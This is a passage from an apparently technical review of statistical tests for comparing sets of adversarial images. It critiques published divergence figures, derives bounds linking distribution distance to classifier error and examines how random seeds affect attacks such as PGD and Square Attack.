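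A permutation test on the MMD first computes the MMD between the two sets. It then pools all the examples, randomly splits them into two new sets of the original sizes, and computes the MMD again. Repeating this split, say, 1,000 times shows which values arise when it doesn't matter which set an example came from. If the original value is above 95% of these values, we reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. If the hypothesis is true, the test wrongly rejects it at most about 5% of the time, whatever that distribution is.

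That guarantee depends on the examples being independent. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) made four adversarial versions of each CIFAR-10 test image with a randomised attack. On sets of this kind, an ordinary permutation test raised false alarms more than 5% of the time. They restored the correct rate with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method for dependent data. A generator that takes random noise can cause the same problem, because it can produce any number of variants of one photograph.

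The other common test is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. If the sets are of equal size and follow the same distribution, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 held-out examples, the standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be very strong evidence of a difference. It would also suggest a total variation distance of at least about 0.2, because the highest expected accuracy any classifier can reach is (1 + d)/2, where d is that distance. Accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence that the distributions are the same, because a better classifier might have found a difference that this one missed.

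*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) trains a neural network to supply the kernel for an MMD test, choosing its parameters to make a true difference as easy as possible to detect, and shows that classifier-based tests are a special case of this approach. The test must use different data from the data used to train the network. *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues, 2019) learns the features from a separate dataset if one is available, and otherwise splits the samples into one part for learning and one for testing.

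A test with few examples often misses a real difference. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) used MMD to compare clean and adversarial images by the internal features of the classifier under attack. The test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They attribute part of this weakness to MMD itself, which in principle responds to any difference but in small samples mostly detects shifts in the average. The adversarial images often differed in how widely their features were spread. A test that compares spread directly, along with how features respond to small random noise, detected nearly every batch of ten at a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale. MMD alone may likewise miss a real difference between two adversarial sets.

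### What the tests have found in adversarial data

Most of this work compares adversarial examples with clean ones. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) made an early comparison of this kind on MNIST. They used a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels, estimated the distribution of the MMD with 10,000 resamplings, and repeated each test 200 times. They counted an attack as confidently detected if all 200 tests rejected the hypothesis that the two sets had the same distribution. This took 50 adversarial images for FGSM with a budget of 0.275. It took 100 for an attack that changed about 20 pixels per image, though 50 per class were enough when they tested each class separately. The test on the whole dataset missed an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image, even with 500 examples.

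Grosse and colleagues also reported the MMD for sets of 1,000 images, including a clean baseline.

| Change to the MNIST images | MMD from the training images |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary test images) | 0.105 |
| Decision-tree attack | 0.1 |
| FGSM, budget 0.07 | 0.281 |
| FGSM, budget 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Mirror image | 0.306 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 |

The baseline is above zero because two finite samples always differ a little and the estimator used here is biased upwards. Without this baseline, the 0.1 for the decision-tree attack might have looked like a small effect. Blurring the images, which is not an attack, moved them further than FGSM did, so a large distance does not show that images were attacked or that an attack is dangerous.

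The figure of 50 does not apply to comparisons between two adversarial sets. FGSM at 0.275 changes nearly every pixel of a clean MNIST digit by more than a quarter of the brightness scale. Two attack runs of the same kind both make changes of that size, so the test must detect whatever difference remains between their outputs. In a simple comparison of averages, a difference one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many examples to detect. Two PGD runs that differ only in their random seed should be indistinguishable however many examples are used.

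The test result also depends on how the images are represented. Gao and colleagues repeated the Gaussian-kernel test on CIFAR-10 pixels with six attacks, and it failed to tell adversarial images from clean ones, as Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had found in 2017. The test succeeded on the same images once they replaced the pixels with features from a trained classifier and tuned the kernel.

A few studies compare adversarial sets with each other. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, showed that one can determine which attack algorithm produced an adversarial example. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) describes a network that identified both the algorithm and the budget from the perturbation alone, meaning the altered image minus the original. Its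 results suggest that the altered images are not enough, presumably because the picture obscures the small change.

The most relevant experiment is in *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021), which attacked three networks of different architectures and trained a classifier to identify the attacked network from the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right between 50% and 83% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 33% for guessing. So the same attack, computed against different models, produces detectably different sets. However, the experiment seems to have used one trained network per architecture, so the differences might come from each network's particular weights rather than its architecture. Two networks with the same architecture and different random seeds might have been just as easy to tell apart.

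Changing the attack's settings had a less consistent effect. On CIFAR-10, Dotter and colleagues could not tell apart three versions of DeepFool that differed in how far they pushed images past the class boundary, with accuracies between 28% and 36%. For FGSM with a cap on each pixel's change, they could tell three perturbation budgets apart about 70% of the time on CIFAR-10 but not at all on MNIST. They did not vary the attack's random seed or compare stages of a generator's training.

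### The AdvFoolGen divergence figures

Ding and colleagues collected the means and variances that AdvFoolGen's encoder produced for its input images at epoch 120 and at four later epochs. They estimated their densities using a Parzen window with a Gaussian kernel, chose the bandwidth by grid search, and computed the KL divergence in both directions.

The 2020 version and the 2021 workshop version conflict. In the table, "forward" means the average is over epoch 120, and all figures are in units of 10¹⁰ nats.

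| Epochs compared | Means, forward (2020) | Means, forward (2021) | Means, reverse (2020) | Variances, forward (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 180 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 1.236 | 135 |
| 120 and 240 | 10.26 | 1.02 | 1.298 | 251.3 |
| 120 and 330 | 10.309 | 1.03 | 1.299 | 253.9 |
| 120 and 360 | 10.313 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 254.6 |

In the workshop version, the forward divergence of the means falls by about 80% after epoch 180, yet the text still says that it increases with distance, which fits the 2020 figures better. The most likely explanation is that Ding and colleagues misplaced a decimal point when they converted the table to a common unit, since two of the three changed figures are almost exactly ten times too small.

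Even those figures do not show a steady drift. The forward divergence doubles between epochs 180 and 240, then rises by only 0.5% over the next 120 epochs. If the mean of a normal distribution moved at a constant speed while its spread stayed the same, the divergence would grow with the square of the time elapsed and be 16 times larger at epoch 360 than at epoch 180. It is only 2.1 times larger. The generator may have stabilized after epoch 240, or the calculation may have reached some upper limit. Beyond epoch 240, the table therefore gives little support to the paper's prediction that images from more distant epochs fool a retrained network more often.

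The size of the figures is a bigger problem. For two normal distributions in one dimension with equal variance, a divergence of 4.91 × 10¹⁰ nats requires means about 313,000 standard deviations apart. Spreading the shift over 1,000 independent dimensions still leaves nearly 10,000 standard deviations in each. If the variances can differ, the forward and reverse figures together would fit a curve at epoch 120 about twice as wide as the one at epoch 180, but the means would still be about 313,000 of the narrower curve's standard deviations apart. Plotted on the same axes, the two curves would be spikes at opposite ends, too thin to see. Yet Ding and colleagues write that all the curves are Gaussian and describe the difference between their plotted curves as "very minute".

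The plots show the data after PCA, and it is unclear whether the table does too. The plots may have left out the direction in which the distributions differ. If Ding and colleagues ran one PCA on all epochs together, a gap that large would normally account for most of the variation and appear in the first component. It might not appear there if the gap is in a coordinate that hardly varies from image to image. If that coordinate's standard deviation were one ten-millionth, a shift of 0.03 between epochs would be enough to produce the reported divergence, and the images might barely change. If they ran a separate PCA for each epoch, subtracting each epoch's average could also have hidden the gap. Ding and colleagues write only that they mapped all the data "to the same dimension", which could mean the same axes or just the same number of axes.

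A numerical cause seems more likely, though this is an inference because the papers give neither the bandwidth nor the number of dimensions. A very small bandwidth would be enough. If a typical sample at epoch 120 is 313,000 bandwidths from its nearest neighbour at epoch 180, the average log ratio is 4.9 × 10¹⁰, however similar the two distributions are. A grid search that scores each bandwidth on the samples used to build the estimate will tend to select the smallest value on the list, because narrower bumps give a higher density at their own centres. This explanation requires the program to have worked with logarithms throughout. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds numbers below about e^−745 to zero, so a log ratio computed directly from two densities would stay far below a billion.

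Another candidate is a sum of p̂ ln(p̂/q̂) over many points that leaves out the volume each point represents. This sum would not be a KL divergence, and it would grow with the height of the density's bumps, which can be enormous in several dimensions. With a bandwidth of 0.05 in ten dimensions, a single bump is about a billion units high.

Comparing two halves of the data from the same epoch would have exposed most of these problems, because the divergence between them should be near zero, but Ding and colleagues do not report this comparison. If the method also gave billions of nats there, the figures in the table would reflect the estimator, not the generator. Even correct figures would come from only one generator, so readers could not tell the effect of training from chance variation between runs.

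Even a correct figure would describe only the encoder's output. The images also depend on the decoder, which changes during training too. If the encoder reversed the sign of every number in its code between two epochs, and the decoder learned to reverse them back, the distribution of the means could change completely while the images stayed exactly the same. An unchanged encoder with a new decoder could also produce very different images. The retrained classifier receives only the images, so its designers needed to compare those.

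### How large a divergence can samples prove?

The number of samples also limits how large a KL divergence any method can guarantee without assumptions about the distributions. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that a lower bound computed from N samples can hardly ever exceed ln N if it must hold with high probability for every pair of distributions. For 10,000 samples, that is 9.2 nats.

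The proof assumes that we know P perfectly and have N samples from Q. It compares Q with a slightly different distribution Q̃, which produces an example from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and an example from P with probability 1/N. The density of Q̃ is everywhere at least 1/N times the density of P, so the log of the ratio of P's density to Q̃'s never exceeds ln N, and KL(P‖Q̃) is therefore at most ln N. But N samples from Q̃ have at least a one in four chance of containing nothing from P, and in that case they look exactly like samples from Q. A procedure that often reports a divergence above ln N on samples from Q will therefore also report one at least a quarter as often on samples from Q̃, where it is wrong. If the procedure is wrong at most 1% of the time, it can report more than ln N at most 4% of the time. Ozair and colleagues restate the result for the usual case, where we have only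 samples from both distributions.

Guaranteeing a divergence of 4.91 × 10¹⁰ nats in this way would take so many samples that the number itself would have about 21 billion digits. The AdvFoolGen table therefore cannot be a distribution-free proof that the epochs are that far apart. But the theorem does not show that the true divergence is small, and it does not rule out estimates without a guarantee or guarantees that rest on assumptions. If the distributions really are Gaussian, as Ding and colleagues write, their KL divergence follows from a simple formula, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate the averages and spreads it uses. Publishing those averages and spreads would have let readers check the table.

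The limit also does not apply to the simpler question of whether two distributions differ at all. The two 3,072-dimensional distributions in the earlier example are 15.36 nats apart. Without assumptions, 10,000 samples are not enough to guarantee a figure that high, but a classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly after seeing far fewer.

### A sound way to compare adversarial sets

To test whether adversarial sets shift between epochs, an experimenter first needs a baseline. The experimenter takes one generator's output at one epoch, with one adversarial version of each photograph, and splits it at random into two halves. The distances between the halves, over many random splits, show the values the method gives when nothing has changed. The sets in every other comparison should be the same size as these halves. The experimenter should also test the method by adding a known shift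 to one half. A method that cannot recover roughly 0.005 nats from a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one dimension, given enough samples, should not be used on harder cases.

The next step compares generators trained from different seeds, and the step after that compares epochs. Five seeds give ten pairs of generators. Seeds come first because two separately trained networks almost never have exactly the same output distribution. With enough images, a test will reject equality for any pair of them, so a small p-value alone is uninformative. The evidence would support Ding and colleagues if the distance between epochs clearly exceeded the split-half baseline and grew with the gap between epochs, and if the shift went in a similar direction for every seed. Comparing the distance between epochs with the distance between seeds shows whether training moves the distribution more than changing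 the seed does.

If two sets contain altered versions of the same photographs, their examples come in pairs, so the permutation test should swap labels only within each pair, or the experimenter should use different photographs for each set. In a classifier test, no version of a photograph from the training part should appear in the held-out part.

Each comparison should use the pixels, the perturbations alone, and the features of a trained network. A difference that appears only in the perturbations may be real but hard for the attacked classifier to detect, while a difference in that classifier's own features is more likely to affect its predictions. The features should come from the same network, with the same weights, for every set, and any PCA should be fitted once to all sets together, so that a change in the measurement isn't mistaken for a difference between the sets.

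As the main measure, held-out classifier accuracy is easier to interpret than KL divergence because it gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. MMD is a useful second measure if the kernel stays fixed across all comparisons. KL divergence is best estimated in only a few dimensions and reported for several bandwidths alongside the split-half baseline. The uncertainty should reflect the number of generators as well as the number of images. Ten thousand images from each of two generators give a precise distance between those generators, but the sample still includes only two training runs. With five seeds, the experimenter can resample whole runs, recompute the distances each time and report the resulting range, which will be wide.

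## When does a difference between sets make a defence fail?

The distance between two adversarial sets limits how much worse a classifier can do on one than on the other, but the actual difference in performance also depends on which examples the classifier gets wrong.

### From distance to error

Take a defended classifier and two adversarial sets, A and B, whose examples have densities p and q. Here an example x means an image together with its correct label. Let ℓ(x) be a loss between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate, and

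error on B − error on A = ∫ ℓ(x) · (q(x) − p(x)) dx

Examples that are more common in A than in B never add to this integral, so leaving them out cannot lower it. For the remaining examples the loss is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot lower the integral either. The result is the integral of q − p over the region where q is larger, which is the total variation distance (TV). Therefore

error on B ≤ error on A + TV(A, B)

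This holds whether B comes from another seed, a later stage of training or a new attack, as long as the classifier stays the same.

*f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) describes a version of this bound for binary classifiers and points out two weaknesses. First, nobody can estimate total variation (TV) distance from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Second, TV is pessimistic, because it allows for any pattern of errors, including ones that no classifier of the type in use would produce. The first weakness is a problem in practice because a classifier test gives only a lower bound on TV, and a guarantee about errors needs an upper bound.

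KL divergence supplies an upper bound through Pinsker's inequality:

TV(A, B) ≤ √( KL / 2 )

Since TV is symmetric, the bound holds with KL in either direction. But TV never exceeds 1, and the right-hand side of Pinsker's inequality reaches 1 when KL is 2 nats, so the inequality gives no information from there on. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) recommends the less familiar Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^−KL), which stays below 1 for every finite divergence. This bound is 0.93 at 2 nats and about one ten-millionth below 1 at 15.36 nats, the divergence in the earlier example with 3,072 dimensions. Even if Ding and colleagues' divergences of billions of nats were correct, they would guarantee nothing about a classifier's errors.

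Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the bound for any loss with a maximum M, under which the loss rises by at most M·√(KL/2). It suggests capping the loss by never letting the classifier give any label a probability below e^−M, which is about 5% for M = 3. The KL divergence in this bound splits into a part for the inputs and a part for the labels given the inputs. The label part matters for attacks without a perturbation budget, because their images may no longer clearly show the original class.

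### The same divergence with and without a failure

Suppose the examples fall into two regions, and the two sets have the same distribution within each region. Set A has 90% of its examples in the first region and 10% in the second, while set B has half in each. The defended classifier misclassifies 2% of examples in the first region and 60% in the second. Its error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8% on A and 31% on B.

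The total variation distance is 0.4, because B has 40 percentage points more of its examples in the second region. The KL divergence of B from A is

KL(B‖A) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

Pinsker's inequality therefore limits the increase in error to 50.5 percentage points. The actual increase is 23.2 points, which is the share of examples that moved (0.4) times the difference between the regions' error rates (58 points).

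Neither distance depends on the classifier, so we can change its error rates and leave both distances as they are.

| Error in first region | Error in second region | Error on A | Error on B | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 7.8% | 31% | +23.2 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 60% | 2% | 54.2% | 31% | −23.2 |

The failure disappears if the classifier has a 5% error rate in both regions. If the original error rates are swapped, the classifier does better on the new set than on the old one. The divergence is 0.51 nats in all three cases, so it doesn't determine by itself whether the defence fails.

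KL divergence can be infinite even when the shift can barely raise the error rate. If B is the same as A except that 1% of its examples fall in a region where A has none, KL(B‖A) is infinite, but the error rate on B can be at most one percentage point higher than on A.

Knowing the error rate on A gives a tighter limit. Whether the classifier errs is a single yes-or-no fact about each example, and reducing examples to one fact cannot increase the KL divergence. If a and b are the error rates on A and B, then

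b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ KL(B‖A)

The left-hand side is the binary kl divergence. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, notes that this form is always at least as tight as Pinsker's relaxation, and that no formula gives b directly but a computer can find it numerically. In the two-region example, this form limits the error on B to 45.3%, compared with 58.3% from Pinsker's inequality. It can also remain useful at 2 nats, where a classifier that errs on 0.1% of A can err on at most 38.6% of B.

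These inequalities are more informative in reverse, because a large rise in error proves, without any density estimate, that two sets differ. If a change of epoch did raise AdvFoolGen's fooling ratio from about 5% to 58.1%, the total variation distance between the two sets of images was at least 0.53, and the KL divergence of the second set from the first was at least 1.08 nats. A failure that severe can therefore occur with a KL divergence of little more than one nat.

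### Do larger distances go with more errors in practice?

Some evidence suggests that distance is a good guide to typical cases, even if the bound based on it is loose in the worst case. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) compares a classifier's accuracy on many constructed test sets with each set's Fréchet distance from the training set, which is based on the averages and spreads of the classifier's internal features. The rank correlation was about −0.91, so accuracy fell quite reliably as distance grew.

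A classifier's accuracy can differ greatly between sets that are about equally far from its training data. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images corrupted in various ways, such as by blur or noise. Two of the corrupted sets had almost identical Fréchet distances from the training data, 223.36 and 224.04, but the classifier's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. The same problem occurred with maximum mean discrepancy, where two sets at 87.63 and 88.35 had accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%.

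The relationship between distance and accuracy also changes with the type of shift. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) fitted this relationship on artificial corruptions, but it did not reliably predict accuracy on natural changes such as sketches and video frames. The drop in the classifier's average confidence predicted accuracy much better, but it is unlikely to work on adversarial examples, since attacks often produce wrong answers with very high confidence.

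Xie and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved from corruptions to PGD. Their method predicts a classifier's accuracy from how far apart its features place the different classes. Corruption pushes the classes together, so less separation means lower accuracy. PGD moved images into the wrong groups but pushed the groups further apart. The method, fitted on corrupted images, predicted accuracy less well on PGD images than the alternatives they tried.

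Robustness seems no easier to predict. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud et al., 2022) trained robust models on some kinds of image and tested them on a new kind. How much robustness carried over did not correlate well with the visual similarity between the training and test images, measured by Fréchet distance. But *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Raj et al., 2022) found that less robustness carried over as CIFAR-100 images were corrupted more heavily and the shift grew. Distance may be useful for comparing stronger and weaker versions of one change, but it is a poor basis for comparing different changes.

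### Measuring how far an attack moves the outputs

An alternative is to measure the difference in the classifier's outputs instead of its inputs. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, do this for a single classifier facing two attacks, as the basis for a training method that prepares models for new attacks. Let h(x) be the list of scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average losses under the two attacks, each at its strongest, with L₁ the larger. For n images drawn independently from the data, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

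L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ ( d₁(xᵢ) + d₂(xᵢ) ) + M₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

Here d₁(xᵢ) is the greatest distance that the first attack can move the outputs from h(xᵢ), their value on the unaltered image, and d₂(xᵢ) is the same distance for the second attack. M₁ is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the outputs, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. The last term allows for having only n images.

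On any one image, the two losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between the two attacked outputs. By the triangle inequality through the unaltered output, that distance is at most d₁ + d₂. The published proof has a minor error in the last term, where it uses a range of M₂ for a loss difference that runs from −M₂ to M₂ and so has a range of 2M₂. The theorem still holds, because replacing negative differences with zero before averaging reduces the range to M₂.

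The assumptions are harder to satisfy than they look, because the loss must both have a maximum and change smoothly as the outputs move. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy has no maximum in general, and point out that the error count, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, does. But the error count jumps at the class boundary, so no finite M₁ works for it. A capped cross-entropy meets both conditions, but a small gap in cross-entropy does not guarantee a small gap in accuracy. For example, if we divide all of a network's scores by 100, its predictions and its error rates under both attacks stay the same, but the output distances, and with them the main term of the bound, become 100 times smaller.

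The bound can also be very loose. For cross-entropy, M₁ is √2. If each attack can move the outputs by an average of one unit, the bound allows the two losses to differ by up to 2.83, which is more than the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes (2.30).

Even so, output distance can bound the difference in loss when input divergence cannot. Suppose every photograph has two adversarial versions, one from a stored set and one from a fresh attack on the retrained classifier. By the first step of the proof, the average losses on the two sets differ by at most M₁ times the average distance between the classifier's outputs on the two versions. If the outputs are nearly the same, the losses are too, even when the KL divergence between the sets of images is infinite. But d₁ and d₂ may both be large for two PGD runs that differ only in their random seed, even though the runs have zero divergence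 and equal expected losses. Output distance also ignores direction, so a move towards the correct answer counts as much as a move away from it.

Dai and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-10 network on a new attack for 25 epochs, with and without their method. The total output distance was correlated with the gap between the loss under the worse of the two attacks and the loss on unaltered images. This is evidence for a companion result about that gap rather than for the theorem about the gap between the attacks. Both quantities tended to increase during fine-tuning, so some correlation was likely anyway. Their theory does not cover comparisons between different models, such as the same network before and after retraining.

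### The blind-spot study

In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) directly tested whether divergence correlates with successful attacks. They compared unaltered training images with unaltered test images, rather than two adversarial sets, and asked whether adversarial training protects images unlike those used in training.

They extracted internal features for both sets of images from a trained network. They then mapped the features to a low dimension with t-SNE, which places similar examples close together. On this map, they estimated the density of each set with a Gaussian kernel and computed KL(train‖test) separately for each class. They did this for both an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. As a second measure, they averaged the distance from each test image to the training set in feature space.

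The adversarially trained classifiers were tested with a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that limits how much each pixel can change. The results count only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Budget (0–1 scale) | KL, robust features | KL, ordinary features | Average distance | Attack success |
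|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 0.4233 | 6.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.3993 | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.6715 | 37.9% |

Both KL columns rank the datasets in the same order as attack success, while the average distance swaps MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Three datasets are too few to establish a relationship, since two unrelated measures would rank them identically one time in six. With the robust features, the correlation between KL and attack success is 0.999, but that is largely because CIFAR-10 is far from the other two on both measures.

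The datasets also differ in ways besides divergence, including image content, network design and perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues chose the smaller budget for Fashion-MNIST because a larger one greatly reduced the model's accuracy. At a budget of 0.3, the attack would have succeeded more often, and the order might have changed.

It is also uncertain whether the divergence causes the attacks to succeed. CIFAR-10's training and test images are a random split of one collection, so the true divergence between their sources should be close to zero. The estimate of 0.571 may mean that the robust network had memorised its training images and represented them differently from new ones. Memorisation could explain both the high divergence and the successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe the KL figures as only a rough characterisation.

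Their evidence within each dataset is stronger, because the model and budget stay the same. They grouped test images by average distance to their five nearest training images in feature space, and attacks succeeded more often in the more distant groups. The trend held on CIFAR-10 with 10, 100 and 1,000 neighbours, and it also appeared on German traffic signs. However, images unlike any training image may be harder to classify, and so closer to a class boundary even when the classifier gets them right.

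### Rescaled images

Zhang and colleagues then looked for blind spots, meaning valid images that the classifier gets right but adversarial training has failed to protect. They changed the contrast and brightness of each test image with x′ = αx + β, where pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, and attacked the result. Because lower contrast makes a given perturbation relatively larger, they also reported attack success under a stricter budget of α times the original.

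| α | β | Accuracy before attack | Success, budget 0.3 | Success, budget 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

On Fashion-MNIST, setting α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 raised attack success from 6.4% to 55.95% under the stricter budget, while accuracy before the attack stayed at about 86%. Two defences with mathematical guarantees for their training images failed in a similar way. Attack success against one of them rose from 2.15% to 80.7% on MNIST.

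This is a real counterpart to the two-region example. The tests with and without attacks start from the same rescaled digits, so the divergence from the original digits is the same in both. When α = 0.7 and β = 0, a background of −0.5 becomes −0.35, so the two sets do not overlap in pixel space and their divergence there is as large as possible. Yet the classifier's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, while its robustness collapsed.

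Distance in feature space failed in the opposite way, because the same change barely altered the distances from test images to their nearest training images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they could not reliably detect the shift from these distances. This weakens their own account of blind spots as images far from the training data, at least by the measure they used.

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that changes to images that preserve their meaning can make robust accuracy unstable even when the model is trained and tested on the changed images. So some versions of a dataset may be harder to defend, even without a mismatch with the training data. That cannot explain the results under the stricter budget, because the changed digits were still defensible and this network had not learned to defend them. A defender who knew α and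 β could reverse the change, clip the pixels to their normal range and pass the image to the original network. A perturbation of at most 0.3α would then become one of at most 0.3, and attack success would be no higher than on the original digits, if the attack finds every vulnerable image.

A likely reason for the failure is that the network had learned to ignore faint marks. During training, an attack could raise a black background to at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the background is already at 0.3 before the attack, so even a small perturbation raises it above the training maximum.

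Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't contradict the robustness that adversarial training is meant to provide. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, rescaling moves a pixel by up to 0.15 and the stricter attack adds up to 0.21, so the final image can be 0.36 away from the original digit, which exceeds the budget of 0.3.

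## What does the random seed change?

Rerunning an attack with a new random seed changes its output by chance alone, unlike rescaling, which shifts a set of images in a chosen direction. This chance variation is the baseline for judging any other shift.

An attack's seed can set PGD's starting point or the noise fed to a generator. It can also set the generator's initial weights before training and, for attacks that work through a collection of images, the order of those images. The attacked model has its own seed, which sets its initial weights and usually the order of its training data. A new attack seed changes how the attack searches for a given model's errors, but the errors themselves can change if the model is retrained with a new seed.

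### Many starts on one model

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

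The final positions, however, were about as far apart as one would expect random points within the budget to be, and the angles between them were close to 90°. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two of these positions, so they were separate peaks, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher peaks than PGD does. They acknowledge that the 100,000 starts could have missed an isolated higher peak.

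Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, object that PGD examples from different starts cluster together. Their method learns a distribution of perturbations for each image and rewards the distribution for being spread out. Across 100 test images, the average distance between two PGD examples of the same image was 1.56, compared with 1.95 for two samples from the learned distribution.

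These figures don't contradict the earlier experiment, because the two groups compare PGD with different things. At the budget Dong and colleagues use for CIFAR images (8 on the 0–255 scale), two uniformly random points would be about 1.42 apart, so the PGD examples are slightly further apart than random points but closer together than the learned samples. Distance alone doesn't determine how similar the perturbations' directions are, because their lengths also matter. If every pixel value had moved by the full budget, a distance of 1.56 between two runs would mean they pushed about 80% of the values the same way, but shorter perturbations could be the same distance apart and at right angles.

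Spreading out the examples made little difference to the attack's strength. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 50.03% under PGD and 49.97% under the learned distribution.

Random noise fed to a generator may change its output very little. Dong and colleagues point out that the average loss over a distribution of perturbations cannot exceed the loss at the single worst one. A generator trained only to raise the loss therefore does best by returning the worst perturbation it can find, whatever the noise. Dong and colleagues reward spread to prevent this.

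### When one start is not enough

The Square Attack relies on chance much more than PGD does. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it for attackers who can see a model's class scores but not its gradients. It first covers the image with thin vertical stripes in random colours, changing the pixels as much as the budget allows. It then repeatedly recolours a square at a random position, and keeps the change only if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest score among the other classes.

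Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the attack with ten seeds on 1,000 images. Against an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack's failure rate was 0.0% with every seed. Against an adversarially trained MNIST network, robust accuracy averaged 87.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The seed had more effect on the length of the search, as the average number of queries per successful attack on the MNIST network was 299, with a standard deviation of 47. These figures combine results from all the images, so two seeds could give the same robust accuracy while fooling the network on different images.

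PGD is less stable on networks with masked gradients, meaning gradients that are a poor guide to where the loss is high. Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST networks against perturbations with a limit on each pixel's change. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked these networks with a limit on the perturbation's overall length instead. An attack with several starts succeeds if any one of them does. The table gives robust accuracy.

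| Maximum length | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

The starting point matters much more here for some images than for others. At a maximum length of 2.5, the attack succeeds on 30.8% of images from one starting point. If each start had that same chance of success on every image, ten starts would reduce robust accuracy to about 3%. The actual figure is 51.3%, so the attack must succeed from almost any start on some images and from almost none on others.

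The gap was even larger for an MNIST defence called clean logit pairing, whose robust accuracy fell from 62.4% with one random start to 4.1% with 10,000. An experimenter who tested such a defence on a single new PGD set could easily think it was robust when the attack had only failed to find the adversarial examples.

### One random pattern for every image

PGD gives each image its own random start, so a large adversarial set averages over thousands of these starts. A universal perturbation attack produces a single pattern per run and adds it to every image, so the set doesn't average out the randomness of that run.

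Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build the pattern v as follows:

1. Start with v = 0 and take the images in a random order.
2. If the current v already changes the classifier's answer on an image, skip that image. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that takes the image, with v added, across a class boundary.
3. Add that change to v, and shrink the result if it exceeds the budget.
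4. Go through the images again until v fools the classifier on a chosen share of them.

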